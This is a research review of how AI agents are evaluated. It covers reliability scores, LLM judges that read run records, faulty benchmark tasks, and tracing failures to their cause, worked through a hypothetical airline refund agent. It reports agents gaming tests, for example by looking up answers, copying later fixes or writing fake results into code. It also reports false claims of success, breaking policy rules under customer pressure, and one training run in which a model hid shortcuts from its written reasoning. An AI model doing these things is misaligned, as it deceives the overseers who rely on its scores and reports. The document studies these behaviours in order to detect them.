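The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency averages the measures for repeated runs, robustness averages the measures for disturbed runs, and predictability is the Brier score. For GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, the overall score is (0.84 + 0.84 + 0.97)/3, or about 0.88.

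The researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The newest models they tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released between February and May 2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives averages over the two benchmarks:

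| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The contrast is partly due to scale. Claude 3 Haiku failed five out of six tasks and still scored 0.69 for reliability, which left little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the shortfall in reliability fell to about half. Reliability still improved more slowly, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

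The equal weights also affect the result. Between the same two models, consistency and robustness each rose by 0.05 and predictability by 0.38, so an airline that cared only about consistency would see far less progress than one that cared only about predictability. The researchers chose their measures before running the experiments, which guards against picking the ones that fit their conclusion. They also say that other weights may suit other uses.

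A bigger difficulty is that predictability depends on accuracy, although the researchers intend all their measures to be independent of it. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.28 at 20% accuracy and 0.82 at 80%. This increase adds 0.18 to its overall reliability, slightly more than the whole difference between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Real agents don't always report 95%, but some of the measured gain in reliability is probably accuracy counted a second time. This strengthens the researchers' main finding, since reliability apart from accuracy may have improved even less than they report.

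As of late November 2026, the tracker still had no model newer than May 2026. Aggarwal and colleagues have since run GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks and measured an outcome consistency of 0.97, which suggests that at least one part of reliability has improved since May. The best model in the tracker scored 0.87, but on different tasks and with a different harness. Scores from the preprint aren't a sound baseline either, because the consistency formula has been corrected and the Princeton team has since blocked three ways in which agents could reach GAIA's answers, one of them through copies online.

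### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that more capable models won't necessarily be reliable. They accept that a perfect model would be, because it would always succeed and could accurately report full confidence. But they say that today's models are far from perfect, and that two models with the same accuracy can still differ as agents A and B did, one failing the same tasks every time and the other failing at random.

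The formula for outcome consistency implies a minimum of (2a − 1)², where a is the average success rate. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Consistency can therefore still vary widely at the accuracy of current models on these benchmarks, so it is worth measuring separately. At 99% accuracy, measuring it separately would add little to the score.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper* that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for unpredictable failures not to matter. At 400 refunds a day, 99% accuracy means four failures a day, 99.9% means two or three a week, and 99.999% means one in about eight months. An airline might well accept two or three failures a week if they involve small refunds, but not if they involve cancelled flights.

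They also doubt that agents are on course for such figures. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%. They have no measurements to support this. Results from the newest models in the tracker support their doubts on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

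The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant, for example, shouldn't produce the same story every time. The researchers reply that users can change the weights, leave out measures that don't suit them, or treat the measures as diagnostic information. That answers the objection, but it also means that no single reliability score or trend applies to everybody. For the refund agent, the airline would keep the measure of consistent outcomes and could drop the measure of consistent steps, as long as a separate check confirms that the agent took the required steps.

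## Reading run records to check how a result was reached

A tester reads an agent's run records to find out whether it took the required steps. The records can also show why a run passed or failed, which a score does not. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of records from public leaderboards and compared their findings with reports from safety organisations. They sorted the problems by the conclusion each undermines: that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, or that the agent is safe to use.

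| What the score leaves out | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Looked-up answers | Agents found the secret strings for hacking challenges in online write-ups | Too high |
| Shortcuts | Coding agents copied a fix from the project's later history | Too high |
| Broken tools | Installing missing software packages raised results on a hacking test by 10% | Too low |
| Refusals | An agent declines the task and the grader records a failure | Too low |
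| Grader faults | A scoring bug understated one model's performance by 16% | Too low here; can go either way |
| Forbidden steps | Web agents acted without the user input that the policy required | None |

A failing score also doesn't show what the agent told the customer. An agent scores zero whether it admits it could not issue a refund or falsely says the money is on its way.

### From a question to a rubric

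Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, divide the work into seven steps:

1. Define the purpose.
2. Organise the records.
3. Explore them.
4. Narrow the question to something observable.
5. Build a scanner, which is any automated way of finding a pattern, from a text search to a model judge.
6. Validate the scanner.
7. Use the results.

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles that cover much of the same material. The tester chooses a conclusion to test, confirms that the records contain the information needed to test it, gets labels that people have checked, and relates those labels to the runs' outcomes.

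How much proof a tester needs depends on why they are reading the records. A tester looking for deleted databases can confirm each case by hand, so they mainly need to avoid missing any. To report that 12% of refunds skip the identity check, a tester has to measure both false alarms and misses. The records must also include enough context to interpret what the agent did. Without the agent's full instructions, for example, nobody can tell whether a shortcut was forbidden.

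The tester then reads some records before automating anything. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at passes and failures, tasks with varying results, runs that came close to a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. For the airline agent, that last group might include refunds issued without checking the fare rules. Samples chosen this way are good for finding problems, but estimating how common those problems are requires a random sample.

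In the researchers' worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The records showed that some agents had declined steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A text search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers replaced the search with a model judge that used four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal.

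The judge's rubric consists of the definitions and examples it applies. For the refund agent, a rubric could define a violation as opening a booking before the identity tool has returned a match. It should also cover unclear cases, such as a record that lacks the tool's reply. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to cheat only if the agent carried out the action and its commands show the purpose. Stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal.

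Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking the judge to explain its decision and cite the relevant step, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the record. Judges do better when long records are split into parts. The prompt should clearly mark where the record begins and ends, because some judges in the team's trials continued the hacking task instead of grading the record.

A program can answer some questions without a judge, such as whether the identity check came before the booking, and this takes very little compute. A judge is better suited to deciding whether the customer really agreed to the amount, because that depends on wording.

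### Checking the judge against people

Precision is the share of flagged runs that people uphold. Recall is the share of all true cases that the judge flags. To estimate both, people have to read some of the runs that the judge did not flag:

true cases ≈ flagged runs × share upheld + unflagged runs × share missed

Suppose a judge flags 80 of 1,000 refund runs for a missing identity check. People read 40 of the flagged runs and confirm 30 violations. They also read 100 of the 920 unflagged runs and find two violations. The estimated total is 80 × 0.75 + 920 × 0.02, or about 78 violations. The judge's estimated precision is 75%, and its estimated recall is 60/78, or about 77%. A tester who read only flagged runs would have estimated 60 violations. The estimate of 78 is still rough, because finding two violations in 100 unflagged runs is compatible with anything from about 2 to 65 among all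 920.

Validation should use runs that played no part in writing the rubric. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 for their refusal judge on 400 samples labeled by one researcher. After reading the results, they changed the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the judge on the validation set, so the second comparison was not independent. In their guide, they also name GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, although they advise revalidating whenever the judge model changes.

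Small validation sets give imprecise estimates of a method's error rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) used a judge to look for unearned passes among 3,810 passing runs, and two of its authors labelled 39 runs to validate the method. Even with perfect agreement on 39 randomly chosen runs, the error rate could still be about 7%.

Human annotators also disagree about whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students who watched recordings of agents operating phones agreed 88.4% of the time. An LLM judge that agrees with one annotator on 90% of runs may therefore be about as good as a second annotator.

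*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries set for a job, compared its judge with five annotators on 100 runs. The annotators were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Most of its false alarms were on runs that one or two annotators had also flagged. In a separate check of 100 runs, an expert found no violations that the judge had missed, but upheld only 36 of the judge's 50 flags. The judge would work well for finding runs for a person to review, but its raw count would overstate the violation rate.

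A judge that reads run records can't detect cheating if the evidence is missing from them. The judge in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which outside auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the script that produced the agent's training data was not in the record.

### Faulty tasks and persuasive customers

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-bench's airline tasks, using records from 13 models. They first asked whether the benchmark understated what the agents could do. They looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded or which the more capable agents failed relatively often. Then they gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the records of failed runs, along with the policy and the answer key, to judge against a rubric. The judges first checked whether the agent had broken a written rule or ignored the customer's request. If it had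 done neither, they looked for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy.

The researchers then checked all 50 tasks by hand and found 25 of them faulty. GPT-5 had flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the faulty ones, and Claude had flagged 33, including 24. A tester who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks.

Dropping the 25 faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score was nearly 50% too low. The agents had almost never passed the dropped tasks consistently, since 20.8% of all 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks and 40.0% of the remaining 25 is 10. Removing any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would also have doubled the score, so the reliability of the correction depends on the evidence that each dropped task was faulty.

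The rubric also can't detect tasks that let bad runs through, because it stops as soon as it reaches a run that passed. Some of the remaining 40.0% could still be unearned.

Their second question was how the agents would cope with pushy customers. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. A judge looked for runs in which the agent gave an improper refund, credit or upgrade after this pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old, but an airline choosing between two newer ones with similar scores would want the same comparison.

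### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Kapoor and colleagues checked the records from part of their 21,730 runs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search records for behaviour described in a rubric. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which agents had come across the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results into their code to pass the tests. Agents booking flights sometimes used the wrong credit card.

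Other records showed problems outside the model. AssistantBench's instructions were to return nothing if an agent could not find an answer, but the harness's instructions were to return a response and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore returned an explanation, which the grader marked wrong. Across three benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

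That 40% does not mean the obstacles caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, then calculating a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. Kapoor's team found that agents which checked their own results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may help, but it may also be easier on tasks the agent would have solved anyway. An experiment that switches checking on and off would show whether it helps.

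The most serious discovery was that worked examples in τ-bench's official code leaked test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed the leak only after they had paid for the runs. The scores could not have exposed it, because an agent can score higher either through ability or by having seen the test tasks.

The team checked a sample of Docent's findings by hand but didn't check anything the tool hadn't flagged, so the eight looked-up answers are a minimum.

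### Successes that break the rules

Some passing runs reach the right result by breaking the rules, as in the 27% to 78% of recorded successes that Cao and colleagues found to be corrupt on τ-bench. To see what this does to consistency, they recalculated the scores using "gated success", which counts a successful run only if it contains none of their six kinds of violation. On the retail tasks, this changed both the scores and the ranking:

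| Model | Success | Gated success | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Judge errors explain little of the drop in pass^4 on the airline tasks, even though one false alarm in four runs is enough to fail a task. GPT-5 had about 120 successful runs there. The judge flagged 32 of them, and the hand check overturned two of those flags, a false-alarm rate of about 1.7% per successful run. That rate would lower pass^4 from 44% to roughly 41%, while the reported gated figure is 18%. Most of the remaining drop comes from real violations, including minor ones such as a misquoted rule.

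The models also differed in their most common violation on the airline tasks. GPT-5's was a forbidden action, Kimi's was a false statement about policy, and Mistral's was misreported data, such as a miscalculated refund. An airline could block many forbidden actions in its booking system, but that would not stop an agent from misquoting a fare rule.

### False reports of success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied runs that failed although the agent reported success. The study covered 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a message claiming a completed action. Advani found these messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". The search agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 failed runs.

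The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but 3% on telecom tasks. Advani cautiously suggests that the telecom share is lower because the simulated customer can check the result independently. Faulty answer keys may also contribute to the difference. τ²-bench inherited the old airline and retail tasks with their errors, so some agents may have truthfully reported a correct refund that was scored as a failure.

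Five models then judged 295 of the runs, using several prompts. Some prompts included the whole record, some left out the closing message, and some added a checklist. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge scored above 0.65 even with the full task specification. The judges gave more credit to runs that ended in confident language, regardless of what had happened in the run. Newer judges may do better on tasks with correct answer keys. All five models are now old, and a judge that correctly accepted a refund would be marked wrong if the answer key was faulty.

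Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, but this score is weak evidence of how good the judges were. They had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the test compared false successes with honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would have called every run a failure with full confidence and scored 0.5.

On τ²-bench, simple classifiers trained on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen, but at best 0.69 when moved between airline and retail tasks. The claim that they find four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge is weaker, because the published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, a judge that flags a tenth of the runs can find at most 22% of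 the false successes. The share the judge found, 13%, is therefore not comparable with the classifier's 72%.

These results are consistent with the good recall in *ScopeBench*, because a judge can cite a forbidden tool call from the record but has no entry to cite for a refund that never happened. For the airline, the better method is to find each message that claims a refund and check the ledger for the payment.

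### Four checks on a recorded pass

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, from the research group of the company Centific, combines several of these methods. It takes a pass that a benchmark has already recorded and applies four checks:

1. **Re-run the grader** on the saved output. The result has to be a pass again.
2. **Trace each answer value to its source.** A program uses the correct answer, which the agent never saw, to pick out the values that earned the score. It then looks for each value in the output of commands the agent ran, in the material it read and in text it typed by hand. If a value's origin remains unclear, GPT-5.5 votes three times, and it takes a majority to reject the run.
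3. **Test the agent's completion claim** against the new grade. Using the new grade keeps an error in the original score from turning an honest report into a false one.
4. **Repeat the task five times** and see whether the score stays in the same band, such as pass or fail.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for an answer about a genetic variant by copying the value from the prompt, although the task required a calculation. The new grade matched the original, and the agent's report was consistent with it. Two of the five repeats then scored zero.

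The researchers tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, and five on Terminal-Bench, which has agents work in a computer's command line. A pass could fail several checks:

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed tracing | 31 | 19 |
| Serious false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Changed band in repeats | 20 | 68 |
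| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The counting rules are strict, because missing evidence counts as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, 11 of the 34 re-grading failures were passes that the researchers could not re-grade or verify, and 9 of the 31 tracing failures had no verdict. Leaving out tasks whose grader can't be re-run raises the share of passes that cleared all four checks to 25.7%. If all the missing results had been favourable, at most 20 more passes would have cleared, for a total of 39 out of 84 (46%). Strict counting could therefore explain at most 20 of the 65 passes that did not clear, or about 31%.

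Failing a regrade does not prove that an agent cheated, since the new grade can differ because the first was wrong or because the saved files or computing environment had changed. In 22 of 84 passes (26%), the agent had apparently not worked out the answer it gave. That figure seems fairly solid for the cases it covers, since the researchers checked all 63 such verdicts for two of the agents by hand, including those on failed runs, and upheld every one.

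An agent can evade tracing by putting a made-up number into a program and running the program. When the researchers planted correct answers in clean runs, tracing caught 36 of the 38 that had no source, but only 2 of the 45 that a script had written.

Unlike the other checks, the repeats test whether the agent would pass again. They largely determine the result on Terminal-Bench, where at least 125 of the 180 passes (69%) would have cleared the remaining checks without them. On Agents' Last Exam, dropping the repeats would raise the total to at most 35 of 84, so most of the problems there are with the grading and the source of the answers. The repeat rule is also lenient, since it requires only that the five new scores agree with each other. One of the 19 passes that cleared all four checks came from a Gemini run whose five repeats all scored zero.

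None of the four checks covers forbidden steps. The airline agent that refunds the right amount without verifying the customer could pass all four, so a refund test also needs a policy check.

### Would better benchmarks make this unnecessary?

Many of these problems are faults in the tests. Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, fixing the tests would be a reasonable alternative to reading thousands of records, but they argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable and tasks get longer.

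*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks the developer used let agents find answers, either in leftover project history or by searching the web. The developer removed the leftover history, then had a judge and people review the runs, and found no significant cheating. Removing the history may well have worked, but the developer needed the review to know that, because agents could still search the web for answers.

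Some benchmarks now make reading run records part of the evaluation. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), PaperBench has a judge look for forbidden web addresses in the records and sends flagged runs for review. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used a judge to help give each of 1,300 long software runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1, where 0.3 marks the first step towards an exploit and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. In *OWE-Bench*, models read every run and people checked each exploit before counting it. Once a reader has found a fault, a tester can often write a program to catch it next time, so better benchmarks need less reading, but they still need some.

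Judging an agent by its results alone is reasonable if any shortcut it found will also be available in real use. An agent that passes a test by copying the fix from later commits in the project's history can't do the same for a new bug, because no one has written the fix yet.

A more practical concern is that having a judge read very long records is expensive, and the judge may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and that reading a few records closely reveals more than extra runs would. The results on false success show that the first claim doesn't hold for every behaviour, so the judge has to be validated for each new question. The second claim is easier to accept for the refund agent. If it skips the identity check every time and still passes, a thousand more runs would make its score look more certain but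 wouldn't reveal the skipped check.

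## Tracing an action or a failure back to its cause

A run record can show that an agent refunded $310 when the airline owed $240. To prevent a repeat, the airline needs to know where the $310 came from. The agent may have relied on an outdated document, given in to the customer or made an arithmetic mistake, and each cause needs a different fix.

### How a trace is built

Engineers usually build a trace from spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or an agent's whole run. Each span should contain:

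- its own identifier, and one shared by every span in the trace
- the identifier of its parent, which is the operation that started it
- the full input and output, or pointers to stored copies
- the versions of the model, prompt, tool and any document involved
- the start and end times, and any error

For the wrong refund, the spans might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
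| 1 | None | Agent handles the request | Ends with a $310 refund |
| 2 | 1 | Open the booking | The ticket cost $310 |
| 3 | 1 | Search the fare rules | Finds the 2025 rules (no fee) and the 2026 rules ($70 fee) |
| 4 | 1 | Receive a message | The customer wants the full $310 back |
| 5 | 1 | Call the model | The model requests a $310 refund |
| 6 | 1 | Run the refund tool | The customer gets $310 |

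If the agent delegates the refund to a second agent, it has to send the trace's identifier and its own span's identifier with the request so that the second agent's spans can join the same trace. If the second agent starts a new trace instead, a link can still connect the two traces. But if another company's tool drops the identifiers, the airline can't trace the refund past that tool.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, has conventions for generative AI that give common names to model calls, tool calls and agent runs, and to details such as the model and token count. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, so the names could change between versions. The conventions made it optional to record the text of prompts and replies, which can be long and contain personal data. An airline that keeps the default settings may therefore have a trace of the agent's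 calls that omits the fare rules and the customer's message.

Full traces are long. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 of them in a format derived from OpenTelemetry. The traces of agents answering GAIA questions averaged about 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million.

### Why the order of events doesn't reveal the cause

In the refund trace, the ticket price, the old rules and the customer's demand all came before the refund, and any of them could explain the $310. The parent links don't show which one did, because they record which operation started another, not which information each operation used. Spans 2 to 6 all have the same parent.

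The recorded input of span 5 is more useful because it shows exactly what the model received. If the search had found the old rules but the harness had cut them from the input, the airline could rule them out. Here, though, the input contains all three. The tester can narrow it down by restoring the state just before span 5, changing one part of the input and running the agent again. Suppose ten runs of each version give these results:

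| Change to the input | Runs that refund $310 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Remove the 2025 rules | 1 of 10 |
| Remove the customer's demand | 8 of 10 |

The old rules caused the wrong refund, and the airline should delete them from its search index. Making the agent firmer with customers would have achieved little.

Sometimes either of two causes is enough to produce the same action. If either the old rules or the customer's demand would lead the agent to refund $310, removing only one changes nothing, so neither looks like a cause. The tester therefore also needs to remove both together.

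### Defining the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding the earliest step whose correction would have saved a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The steps before t stay the same, and the later ones change as a result of the correction. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one counts as the cause.

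The definition assumes that the agent acts correctly after the correction. A real agent might read the right rules and still give in to the customer, so a correction that prevents the failure under the definition may not prevent it when the same agent runs again.

Choosing the earliest step is also only one way to decide among several candidates. Suppose the agent relies on the old rules, a second agent that checks amounts approves the $310, and the first agent then pays it. Correcting any of these three steps would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues would choose the use of the old rules. So would Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, who look for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would choose the approval, because they hold a checker responsible for missing an error it should have caught.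 Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the first write that puts the correct final state out of reach, which is the payment if the agent can't take the money back.

All of these answers are useful to the airline. Its engineers need to fix the old rules, the approval shows that the checking agent doesn't work, and the payment is the last step where a block would have helped. But a method that names the approval will score zero on a benchmark that labels the old rules as the cause.

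People disagree about the step too. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long runs, annotators named different root steps in 185 of 310 paired comparisons, and only 31 of those 185 differed by five steps or fewer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) dropped 24 of 110 coding runs because no two of three annotators chose the same step. But agreement can be much higher. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, annotators agreed on the exact step 85.8% of the time before they discussed their differences. They were trained to distinguish the final symptom from the earliest cause, and could look at screenshots and recordings.

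### How well models find the step

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. GPT-4o read the agents' outputs to find the step that caused each failure, and in half of the tests it also had the correct answer to the task. The best method for this had GPT-4o read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake. It found the exact step in 14.2% of cases, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Both figures are averages that give equal weight to hand-built and automatically generated systems.

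Later methods do much better on these runs. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o map which steps used information from earlier ones, follow errors along those links and choose up to four candidate steps. GPT-4o then judged which correction would have made the run succeed, without running the agents again. It found the exact step in 32.8% of failures in the hand-built system and 50.0% in the generated ones. The method includes rules for assigning blame, for example between the author of a plan and the agent that carries it out, so part of the gain may come from matching the annotators' habits. Three newer models did worse with the same method, finding the step in 25–29% of failures in the hand-built system and about 40% in the generated ones.

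The results below come from different tasks and definitions, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Study | Failed runs | What the method was shown | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | Outputs, with and without the correct answer | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | The same 184 | Outputs without the correct answer | 32.8% and 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | Outputs and the correct answer | 17% |
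| Chen and colleagues | The same 220 | Also inputs, settings and system design | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 220 | Also the ability to re-run the system | 33.3% |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 | Full record, tool descriptions and any written policy | 36–83%, depending on the task |

Chen and colleagues' results are the most useful for deciding what to record. Removing only the inputs lowered accuracy from 30% to 19%, and removing only the settings and system design lowered it to 23%. They also found that for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. The three-percentage-point gain from re-running is less certain, because it amounts to only about seven of the 220 runs.

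Barke and colleagues' system turns the tool descriptions, any policy and the run so far into specific rules, then checks each step against them. In one run, it recounted the T-shirts in a tool's reply and found that the agent had given the customer the wrong number. GPT-5 then acts as the judge, using the list of broken rules and the evidence for each. On 39 failed retail runs from τ-bench, this raised exact-step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. On 42 runs that handled cloud incidents, accuracy was 82.5%, but the judge alone scored 80.2%, and half of those runs had three steps or fewer. The published figures use the best variant for each kind of task, so they somewhat overstate the system's accuracy.

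*TRAIL* tests whether a model can find every error in a trace and name its type. Its 148 traces contain 841 labelled errors. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18.3% of errors in the GAIA traces and 5.0% in the coding traces. Newer models can probably handle these long traces better.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically for failure attribution. On another dataset, it found the exact step responsible in 63.3% of cases, compared with 32.7% for the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

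### When a high score needs no understanding

A method can find the labelled step without explaining the failure. On three sets of τ-bench failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent gave up without taking any harmful action. No single step had made success impossible in these cases, so the convention was to label the point where the agent stopped.

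Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, and found a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). On those 66, always naming the last step as the cause did little better than chance. With GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the share of failures with such a step was 87.4%, so a tester needs to measure this share for each agent and set of tasks. The tester should also report how far a method beats the best simple rule, such as always naming the first or last step.

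Training on the labels can make this problem worse. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges trained on one benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. They had learned to look for the place where the agent's written reasoning stopped. Adding more reasoning after that point lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

### Scoring a diagnosis by running it

A tester can avoid labels by making the correction and seeing whether it works. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. A model read the failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran a placebo, in which the agent repeated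 its original action and then continued:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo is necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the researchers chose steps at random and changed nothing, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a worthless diagnosis would have got credit for those successes.

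In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the only fault was in the email to the customer. Nine of 13 models rewrote that email at step 43. For most of the nine, all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, so they scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. With the placebo at step 42, three of five succeeded, probably because the agent got to write the email again, so Gemini's diagnosis scored −60 points.

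Grok 4.7 had the best average score, 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For five of the 62 failures, no model found the cause.

Canale and Soulis point out that an action can repair a run without correcting the earliest cause of the failure. If the airline's checking agent had rejected the $310, the customer would have received the right refund, but the old rules would still be in the search index. Causal repair therefore tests whether someone knows how to repair the run, which is slightly different from knowing why it went wrong.

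### Linking an agent's claims to evidence

A reviewer often starts with an agent's claim, such as "I have refunded $240", and wants to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system built for this kind of review. A program runs alongside the agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into units of work and links each unit to the files it used or produced, the checks that followed and the claims it supports. If someone adapted the system to the airline, a reviewer could trace the refund claim to the payment service's confirmation, then to the refund call and the fare rules.

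Kim and colleagues give two examples, both with the coding agent Codex. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data and repaired its script after it crashed. The links connected the final report to the repaired script and the tables that script produced. In the other, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for networks of linked points. After the function's first tests passed, the agent checked how the library's existing functions handle points missing from the network, then added a fix and another test. The agent mentioned one passing test run in its final message, while the trace showed which test covered which behaviour.

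The examples show that the system can build such links for real sessions and that a reviewer can follow them back to the original records, but not how often the links are correct. Kim and colleagues did not count wrong or missing links, plant errors for reviewers to find, or compare reviewers who had the system with reviewers who had only the plain record. They acknowledge that the model's choices "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong", which is why the dashboard keeps the original records available.

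A correct link between evidence and a claim doesn't show that the evidence led the agent to make the claim. The 2026 fare rules support a refund of $240, but the agent may have copied that figure from the customer's message without using the rules. If so, it could overpay the next customer who asks for too much.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the model generates this text too, and nothing guarantees that it mentions everything that influenced the action. If the agent wrote "the fare rules allow a full refund", the rules would look like the cause. But the agent might write that sentence and still refund $240 in a re-run without the customer's demand.

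Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied its penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

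This was one training run with an unusual fault, so the figures don't measure how often other models leave influences out of their reasoning. They do show that a reviewer can't assume something had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. An explicit mention is more informative. If the agent writes that it is using the 2025 rules, the tester should remove those rules first when re-running the decision. Recording the model's full input is still more important than recording its reasoning, because the tester can't re-run the decision without the input.

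### A test of traceability

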